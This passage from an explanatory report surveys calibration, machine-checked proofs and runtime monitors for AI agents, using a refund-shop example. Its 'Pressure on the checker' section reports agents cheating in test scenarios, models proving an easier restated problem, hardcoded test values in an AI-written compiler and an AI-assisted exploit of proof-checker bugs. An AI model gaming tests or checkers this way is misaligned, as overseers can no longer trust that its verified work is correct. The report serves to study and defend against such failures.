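3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$th smallest score.
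4. For a new request, score all four options in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model assigns 0.6 to a full refund and 0.35 to a partial refund, the set contains both, and a staff member chooses. When it assigns 0.9 to a full refund, the set contains only that option, and the system can act alone.

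This works because the score for the new request's right decision, though unknown, can be ranked alongside the 999 calibration scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 900/1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the right decision. The argument requires only that the 1,000 cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so it holds however accurate the model is.

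The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests. A system calibrated once may therefore fall below it, but Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with about 1,000 calibration cases the true figure will usually lie between 88% and 92%.

Very low error targets again require a lot of data. With 999 calibration cases, the lowest usable target is 0.1%, where the cut-off is the largest calibration score. For any lower target, the prediction set has to contain every option. A target of one in a million would need 999,999 cases, however good the model is.

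The guarantee is also an average over all requests, including those that go to staff. If half the sets contain a single option and all the misses fall among them, the system will be wrong in 20% of the decisions it makes alone, even though 90% of all sets contain the right option. A shop that cares most about these automatic decisions should directly control their error rate, called the selective risk.

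### What a stronger model adds

Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee comes from the calibration, so it would hold even for a model that scored the shop's four options at random. That model's sets would need to contain 3.6 of the four options on average to include the right one 90% of the time, and staff would have to decide nearly every request. Greater capability makes the guarantee more useful, because a strong model that usually gives the right option a high probability would produce mostly single-option sets and save staff much of that work.

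Tests on real models show the same pattern. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the share of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, for both a Qwen model and a Jais model. But at the 90% target, Qwen's sets included every option for 25% of English questions and 40% of Arabic questions, compared with 55% and 67% for Jais. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) likewise found that better-performing models needed smaller sets to meet the same target.

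The sets can be valid but too large to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied a standard version of the method to next-token prediction. The sets contained the right token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens.

The choice of confidence measure can affect how many questions a model can answer more than the choice of model does. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers to science questions and let them answer only when they were confident enough to keep errors at 10%. Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions and the smaller Qwen-1.5B about 10%. When confidence was measured instead by the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9%. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, self-checking did worse than a different likelihood score, so an operator would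 have to compare measures on its own task.

### Answers with many parts

A language model can word an answer in endless ways, so a program cannot score every possible answer as it would score four refund options. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that draws answers from the model one at a time, discards those that are poor or nearly identical to earlier ones, and stops when the set is good enough. The method uses calibration data to choose the rules for discarding and stopping, so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with the chosen probability. With at most 20 samples per question, it met its targets on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. It abstains when a target cannot be reached with so few samples. When it does return a set of X-ray reports, a radiologist must still find an acceptable one among them.

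*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer and makes it less specific by removing claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into separate claims, then counted how many of five further answers contained each claim. The calibration data determine how often a claim must recur to stay in the answer. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the main facts of his career.

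The filter guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every claim it leaves in an answer is correct. For biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from less than a third to about 80% by removing about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 50 questions of each type, so the actual share varied considerably with the choice of calibration questions. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. If the calibration labels were wrong, the filter would guarantee only that the remaining claims would be labelled correct, even if some were false.

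If the filter removes every claim from an answer, the empty answer also counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that could consult reference documents and found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. Filtering can only remove claims, so it cannot supply information that an answer lacks. Chen and colleagues suggest also measuring how often the filtered answer still contains enough information to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

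### Decisions made in sequence

As with the shop's monthly reconciliation, we can infer little about the reliability of a whole task from a 90% guarantee for each step, because it also depends on the number of steps and on whether the errors fall in the same tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence at each step does not imply accurate confidence in the whole run. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

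In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by calibrating on whole tasks. A language model proposes several next actions for a robot, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the robot asks a person whenever more than one action passes a confidence cut-off. For tasks with several steps, they set the cut-off using the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step, so that a single cut-off covers the entire sequence. The robots reached the chosen success rate with 10–24% less human help than other methods needed.

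The calibration set must consist of complete tasks. Longer tasks contain more chances for a low score, which loosens the cut-off and leads to more questions. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it would not hold if a tired employee approved whatever appeared first.

Another approach limits how far a new system may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. The old system's records show which of its actions caused harm, and an engineer can reweight those records to estimate the risk of a new system that takes the same actions more or less often. But an engineer who estimates the risk of many new versions, and picks the one that departs furthest from the old system with an acceptable estimate, will tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Conformal Policy Control*. They cap each action's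 probability at $\beta$ times its probability under the old system, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and raise $\beta$ until the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, reaches the user's limit.

In a simulated design task, a small language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy certain constraints. Without the cap, the share of proposals that violated them rose above 80%. With the cap, it stayed close to the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts. No shop would accept such limits for refunds, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it is practical at low risk. The method also requires that the old system took each action at least occasionally. If it never paid refunds above $500, its records can't be used to estimate how risky those refunds are.

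Calibration can also reduce costs. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trained a system to coordinate agents as cheaply as possible while adjusting its cut-off as results came in. On questions that require several facts, the system met its reliability targets at up to 30% lower cost than other cost-saving methods.

### Groups that the average hides

In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B meet a 90% target. Gift-card customers make 2% of the shop's requests, so the shop could fail every one of them and still meet a 98% target.

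Real gaps are smaller but can be substantial. In the medical test, with a 90% target, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for 81% to 96% of questions in English, depending on the subject, and 78% to 96% in Arabic. The lowest English figure came from 74 microbiology questions and could be due to chance, given how many subjects there were. The lowest Arabic figure came from 128 surgery questions and is unlikely to be due to chance.

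Calibrating each group separately would fix this. For gift-card requests, the right decision would always have a score of about 0.98, so the cut-off would rise to match and the set would contain both "approve" and "refuse". Every gift-card request would then go to staff, as the shop would want until it could repair the model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) extends group-by-group risk control to models that abstain.

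Calibrating each group separately requires enough cases from each one. The shop would have to go through about 50,000 requests in an ordinary sample to find 1,000 gift-card requests. It would also have to suspect that gift cards were a problem. A guarantee for every individual request is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

### When the requests change

The proof fails if new requests come from a different source than the calibration set. Chen and colleagues found that the factuality guarantee did not hold when the type of question changed or when distractors were added to mislead the filter. The shop would face the same problem if dishonest customers learned which wordings made the model confident.

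If only the mix of requests changes, and the shop knows the new mix, it can restore the guarantee by reweighting its calibration cases. Suppose returns of unwanted presents make up 5% of the calibration set but 50% of requests in January. The shop would count each of those cases ten times as much as before, and each of the others about half as much. The 1,000 cases would then provide only as much information as about 190 equally weighted ones, so the share of sets containing the right decision would typically lie between 86% and 94%, instead of between 88% and 92%.

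If requests drift in unknown ways, the shop can give recent cases more weight or use only the latest ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound on the resulting loss:

$$P(\text{set contains the right answer})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of calibration case $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ measures how much the source of requests has changed since that case, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If $\epsilon_i$ is at most 0.01 for every case, the shop loses at most two percentage points. The formula shows why recent cases are better, but nobody knows $\epsilon_i$ in practice, so the shop can't use the formula to promise a specific number. Staff would also have to keep checking a sample of new decisions, including ones the model was confident about. Prinster and colleagues recommend statistical monitoring to detect when to recalibrate.

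Reweighting cannot help if the right decision for a given request changes. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it has to work out the right decisions for its calibration cases again. When its provider updates the model, the shop needs a new cut-off, but it can set one by running the new model on the same cases, as long as that model was not trained on them.

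## Can software written by a model be proved correct?

Calibration gives the shop a guarantee that lapses when customers' requests change, and the shop has to renew it whenever its provider replaces the model. For the parts of its policy that are exact rules, the shop could instead ask a model to write an ordinary program and a proof that it follows them. A separate program can check the proof, so the model doesn't have to be reliable, and the proof still holds after the provider retires the model. By late 2026, models could write such proofs on a very large scale. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and much of what people want from software is hard to specify.

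### An unreliable writer and a strict checker

Suppose a model writes a correct program with a valid proof only once in 100 attempts. If the proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, developers can let the model keep trying until one passes. There is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will pass. Failed attempts cost money but do no harm, because the checker rejects hallucinated proofs and the model has to try again. The measure that matters is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument for pairing language models with proof checkers.

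Retrying is riskier if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the shop uses tests instead of a proof checker, and the tests wrongly pass one bad program in 1,000.

| Share of the model's programs that are correct | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.01% |

If the shop relies on imperfect tests, the correctness of the programs it accepts still depends on the model's quality. A perfect checker removes that dependence, because every program it accepts meets the specification. A better model then produces acceptable programs faster and at lower cost. It can also write harder programs that pass the checker, which can widen the range of software the shop can guarantee.

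A checker also makes better use of several models than a vote does. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model was right on almost every question, but the majority vote was right much less often. If a program could have recognized the right answers, one correct model per question would have been enough.

### Tests, properties and proofs

Suppose the shop asks a model for a function that sorts refund amounts from smallest to largest. An example test runs it on a list such as 3, 1, 2 and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3. A pass shows only that the function is right on that list. A function that only stored the answers to the tests would pass too. This is a real risk with models. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a 100,000-line C compiler by Anthropic's agents that contains fixed values put there to satisfy its tests.

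In property-based testing, the developer states a property that every output should have, and a program checks it on thousands of random inputs. Nobody has to work out the answers in advance, and a function can't pass by storing them. If 3,000 random lists produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the function fails on at most one list in 1,000. But this bound applies only to lists generated the same way. If a function wrongly drops repeated amounts, and each test list contains ten random whole numbers between 1 and a billion, only about one list in 22 million has a repeat. The tests will almost certainly miss the fault, even though the shop's real lists are full of repeated prices. Finding it depends on the developer thinking to generate repeats deliberately, as an experienced one would.

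A machine-checked proof that a sorting function is correct covers every list. Insertion sort, for example, starts with an empty result and adds the numbers one at a time, putting each just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The empty result is in order, and each insertion keeps it in order because everything ahead of the new number is smaller and everything behind it is at least as large. Each insertion also adds one number and removes none. The function therefore sorts lists of every length, including those too long to test.

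A computer can check this argument if the model writes it in a language such as Lean, which is used for both programs and proofs. Lean's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, then checks every step. De Moura is Lean's chief architect.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Inputs with known answers | The function is right on those inputs |
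| Property-based tests | A property and a source of random inputs | A limit on the failure rate for inputs from that source |
| Machine-checked proof | A property and a proof | The property holds for every input, if the trusted base is correct |

Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, compares tests to experiments because a single failure can show that a program is wrong, but no ordinary number of passes can show that it is right. Tests are still useful alongside proofs because they take little effort and can reveal that a developer stated the wrong property.

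### What the specification leaves out

The obvious specification for a sorting function is that its output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does in a line or two. Each condition added to the specification rules out some wrong functions and may leave others.

| Specification | A wrong function that meets it |
|---|---|
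| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| It also contains the same values as the input | Turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 |
| Each value also occurs as often as in the input | None |

The last version allows only one output for any list of numbers, but it doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried every arrangement until it found one in order would meet the specification, but a list of 20 amounts has more than two quintillion arrangements. If the shop sorted whole refund records instead of amounts, the specification would also not determine which of two $30 requests comes first.

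De Moura gives a more serious example from cryptography. A program that encrypts messages can give the right output every time and still take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the running time can learn about the key. A proof would rule this out only if the specification required that the running time not depend on the key.

One precaution is to test the specification by checking that it accepts some right answers and rejects some wrong ones. Testing an empty list would have revealed the first gap in the table, but the third is easy to miss. De Moura suggests another method, which is to use a slow but simple program as the specification. Insertion sort is slow on long lists, but a person can read it and see that it works. A model could then write a faster sorting function and prove that its output always matches insertion sort's, so the shop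 would have to trust only the simple version.

### A verified library and its two bugs

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original. Claude had chosen the size limit to make the proof easier. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a later version in which the user sets the limit.

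This theorem has a gap much like those in the sorting example. Two functions that copied the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. The existing tests cover some of these missing requirements but don't prove that the code meets them.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looking for crashes. Another Claude agent did the work, using a copy of the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't know anyone had verified the code. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

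The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. A 156-byte archive can be marked as containing several billion gigabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requests close to $2^{64}$ bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records, the total exceeds the largest number the processor can hold, and the count starts again from zero. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program may write far more data than fits.

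The runtime is part of the trusted base, along with the specification, the kernel, the compiler and the processor. The proof assumed that the runtime worked. kirancodes compares the archive bug to the bugs that earlier tests found in CompCert, a verified C compiler, all of which were in its unverified parts.

The absence of memory errors in the verified code is impressive, but the proofs only partly explain it. Lean prevents many such errors in any program, and the agent attributed the result to the language. Fuzzing for crashes also wouldn't show whether the decompressed data were correct, which is the subject of the main theorem.

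### From exercises to Fermat's Last Theorem

Several benchmarks measure how well models write verified programs. *VERINA* (2025) and CLEVER do so in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) also covers two other languages, Dafny and Verus. "Vericoding" means that a person writes a formal specification and the model writes both the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes it from easier exercises such as DafnyBench, in which the model only adds the hints that a verifier needs to finish a proof. The vericoding benchmark's scores from September 2025 include these:

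| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hints (DafnyBench) | 89% (Claude Opus) | 97% |
| Program and proof in Dafny | 76% (GPT-5) | 87% |
| Program and proof in Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 47% |
| Program and proof in Lean (4,006 tasks) | 38% (GPT-5) | 42% |

Dafny and Verus pass each claim to a solver, a program that searches for a proof automatically, and the model has to help only when the solver fails. In Lean, the model usually has to supply much more of the proof. Because the checker identifies which attempts succeed, the last column is the one that matters to someone who can run every model.

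These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Around the same time, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described a Claude agent that could complete many steps of a proof but needed an expert to manage the project. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people guided the agents only by occasionally telling them what to do next. The agents followed the published argument of Andrew Wiles and others, writing out every step so that a computer could check it. Mathematicians had expected this work to take years.

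The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being proved correctly, and nothing checked the agents' work, the chance that every proof was correct would be about one in seven trillion. Errors did not build up this way because each proof had to pass Lean's checks. Lean can't check whether a planned theorem is true or worth proving, so the agents also reviewed one another's theorem statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that these reviews caught several false statements early.

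iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the project in November with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave them a head start of 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt. One agent had put the chance of completing the hardest part at less than 1%, but about 750 agents then split that part into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it. The agent's poor forecast did not affect the result, whereas a system that relied on the model's confidence would have stopped.

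Other projects are comparable in size. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The company has also converted the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Aditya Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

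Models also produce a great deal of mathematics without such checks. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them, because of a sign error. A checker would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, unless the formal statement contained the same mistake.

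### Pressure on the checker

The wrong programs discussed so far were accidents, but a model trained to pass checks may also look for ways to pass without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These scenarios do not measure cheating on proofs, but the results are a reason to doubt the earlier calculation about imperfect tests, which assumed that a bad program had a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. That chance could be much higher if a model is trying to get a bad program past the tests.

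Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead. The remedy is for someone other than the model to specify the statement to be proved. In the Fermat project, people wrote the one-line goal, and a tool called comparator then confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

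Exploiting a flaw in the checker is harder, but it has happened. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians believe this but have not proved it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. The kernel failed to check one part of some unusual definitions, so someone could put something invalid there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

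The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote independently in a different language. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's explanation that nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but had an unrelated bug. In that part, the proof used exactly the kind of expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the design.

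The voting arithmetic for independent programs therefore doesn't apply here. Two checkers with different bugs will almost never accept the same false proof by chance, but an attacker who knows both bugs can build a false proof that both checkers accept. A second checker still makes this harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in each.

Three other flaws came to light in 2026 or are of the same kind:

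- A week before the fix for the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable to that one, but Lean's notes on the later release (2026) state that the Collatz bug worked even against comparator.
- In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a proof of a few lines. It relied on a function for cutting up text that gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The kernel was sound, but the proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists this option among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could spot it.
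- Solvers have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so changing tools would not remove the risk.

These cases refute de Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed", but they weaken the case for machine-checked proof less than they might appear to. A proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug, because Lean's ordinary interface catches the invalid part, and an attacker has to bypass that interface. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after receiving the report. Anyone can then rerun old proofs on the repaired kernel, and the valid ones will still pass. A software team that relied on a faulty test would have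 no similarly easy way to find out which of its programs were wrong.

More capable models will probably find more flaws in proof checkers. This helps developers who look for the flaws first, and a kernel of a few thousand lines can contain only a limited number. The danger is greatest for someone who lets a model write the proof, runs only one outdated checker and never reads the list of assumptions.

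### How software differs from mathematics

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and has not changed since about 1637. A person can check that line in a few minutes and ignore the 13 million lines below it. Proofs are most valuable when the specification is far shorter than the work it describes.

The refund policy is different because its specification, "Approve if the request comes within 30 days of delivery and the amount is no more than the price", is almost identical to the program. If the manager meant 30 working days, both will contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. The shop would gain more from proving something that should be true whatever the details of the policy, such as that total refunds on an order never exceed its price.

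Software requirements also change. If the shop shortens the refund period to 14 days, the old proof is still valid, but it only shows that the program follows the old rule. Someone has to change the specification, and a model then has to change the program and proof. Capable models make the second step much less work, but the shop still has to work out which of its other rules should change too.

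Most programs depend on systems that nobody has verified. Suppose the shop's program asks the bank to pay a refund and receives no reply. If it asks again, the bank might pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer might get nothing. An engineer can prove that the customer receives exactly one payment only by assuming something about the bank, for instance that it ignores a second request with the same reference number. If that assumption is false, the proof doesn't guarantee exactly one payment.

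Timing also makes correctness harder to prove. Two copies of the program might check the same order at the same moment, both find that nobody has refunded it, and both pay, even though each copy handles a single request correctly. To rule this out, a proof has to cover every sequence in which the two copies' steps can occur. De Moura describes a tool, Veil, that does this for protocols in which many computers have to agree. While verifying one such protocol, Rabia, Veil's developers found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two other tools had missed.

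### Will verified software become ordinary?

Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs of correctness common, mainly by lowering their cost. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Each line of code required half a day of work by a rare specialist. For most software, the bugs cost less than a proof would, and users bear much of that cost. If models can write the proofs, the main expense disappears. Kleppmann also argues that AI increases the need for proof, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that models write. In December 2025, he expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years.

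Events in mathematics have since supported this forecast. Writing out Wiles's proof is in some ways a harder test than seL4, because it has 65 times as many lines. But the agents started with an argument that experts had already checked and a library that defined the goal, neither of which exists for a new program.

De Moura also argues that proofs let engineers combine components safely. Two components can each pass their own tests but fail together because they make different assumptions. If each is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is also correct. This would be an advance on chaining unproved steps, where each added step lowers reliability. But it requires a proof that each component meets the next one's assumptions. Both of lean-zip's bugs arose where the file reader passed an unchecked number to the memory system, a boundary that no theorem covered.

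De Moura concludes from lean-zip that the quality of the tools, rather than AI capability, is now the barrier to verified software. As Lean's architect, he has an interest in that conclusion, and his evidence is mixed. He notes that zlib has a clear published format and is simpler than a database. In February 2026 he wrote that AI could not yet prove Anthropic's C compiler correct, so capability was then still a barrier for larger programs, though perhaps not for long.

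Kleppmann and de Moura accept that the main difficulty will then move to the specification. Both consider this progress, Kleppmann because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof, and de Moura because it is easier to write than an optimized program. Models can help by drafting specifications and explaining them in plain language. But if the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding and the checker will still accept the proof, so somebody who knows what the program is for has to read the specification.

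A person can accept a machine-checked proof without following the argument, but someone still has to check that the formal version corresponds to the actual problem. A recent case from physics illustrates this. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of one part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists compared the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, with the problem and confirmed that they matched. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The comparison alone took them about two weeks, even though mathematicians had already stated the problem carefully.

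Few businesses have stated their requirements that carefully, so verified software will probably become common first where short or published specifications already exist, as in compression, cryptography, file formats and storage. In these areas, more capable models increase what engineers can guarantee, rather than only lowering a failure rate that has to be measured. Programs that mostly implement changing business rules will gain less, because reading their specifications is nearly as much work as reading the programs.

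The shop could both build on verified libraries and have a model prove that its payment program never refunds more than the price and applies the 30-day limit correctly to the dates it receives. If a language model supplies those dates by reading customers' messages, the proof doesn't cover whether it reads them correctly. If a customer writes that a parcel "came last Tuesday" and the model picks the wrong Tuesday, the proof will still hold, but the program will apply the limit to the wrong date.

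## How can a system limit the effect of a wrong decision?

Even if the model picks the wrong Tuesday, the shop's payment program won't pay out more than the customer spent. The shop can add similar limits for any rule that a program can check against reliable records, and they hold however often the model is wrong. These limits can't ensure that a customer deserved a refund. The usual safeguard for that judgement is human approval, which misses many errors. More capable models run into the limits less often, but people also give them wider permissions.

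### A monitor between the model and its tools

In runtime enforcement, a simple trusted program called a monitor checks each action the model proposes and allows, blocks, replaces or delays it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, so the monitor doesn't rely on the model to notice its mistakes or obey its prompt. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm it.

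In the 1990s, control engineers developed a way to limit the effect of a controller's wrong decisions. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced but not fully verified controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A verified decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup when danger is imminent. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), this keeps the machine under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

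The system has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs up to 2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every half second, the robot may cover another metre before the next check. The module must therefore hand over at any check that finds the robot within 3 metres of a wall, even if the advanced controller was about to turn. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can always keep the machine safe from that state.

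Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Its case study of groups of F-16 aircraft proves that no collisions would occur, even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows, and they find every state from which the learner can still avoid breaking the rule. The shield forbids actions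 that might lead to any other state and lets the learner choose among the rest. In one example, a water tank must never run dry, and its inflow valve must stay open or closed for at least three steps after each change. When the water is low, the shield forbids closing the valve because the tank might empty before the learner could open it again.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it improved with practice but was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, it learned faster and never crashed, even early in training. The guarantee depends on the model of the environment, not on the car's skill. If a real car could skid further than the model allowed, the shield might act too late.

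### Which refund rules can a monitor enforce?

The refund shop has an easier problem than an aircraft designer because its backup can hold a request until staff can handle it. Working out which rules a program can check from the shop's records is harder.

| Requirement | What the monitor can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | Amounts in the order record | The recorded price |
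| Identity was checked | A successful login during this conversation | Someone else may be using the account |
| The customer confirmed the refund | The customer's own reply | The customer may have misunderstood the offer |
| The customer deserved the refund | Nothing in the records settles this | The customer's story, or the model's reading of it |

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into two kinds of rule. One forbids an action while a condition holds, and the other blocks an action until a condition holds, as with the identity check. The system takes its facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy the identity rule by writing that it has checked the user's identity.

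The shop could try to turn its last requirement into a rule by demanding a photograph of the damage. The monitor could then guarantee that every refund for damaged goods came with a photograph, but the photograph might show a different parcel.

Enforceable rules limit the total loss only if the monitor controls every way the agent can give customers money or credit. A cap on refunds isn't enough if the agent can issue gift vouchers instead. Nor is a cap on each order, because the agent can make many wrong refunds. If it wrongly approved 1,000 refunds of $50, the shop would lose $50,000 without breaking the price rule. A limit of $5,000 a day on automatic refunds would cap the daily loss from them whatever the model did, although it would also delay valid refunds on a busy day.

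Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of adding such rules to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's booking system carries out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures by an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Four simple checks on proposed changes raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 42%, and the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

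In one task, the customer gives a false account to obtain a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so at most once in 16. The check uses the booking record, so the customer's account doesn't affect the result.

An agent whose wrong action is blocked may still not find the right one. On another task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. The rules can also be wrong. A check on baggage allowances blocked 42 actions, 40 of which were correct, and it would have blocked those 40 again every time. Reddy and colleagues also let an action go ahead if the check crashes, to avoid accidentally blocking valid actions. A shop that wanted a guarantee would have to hold the refund instead.

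### Limiting the format and the permissions

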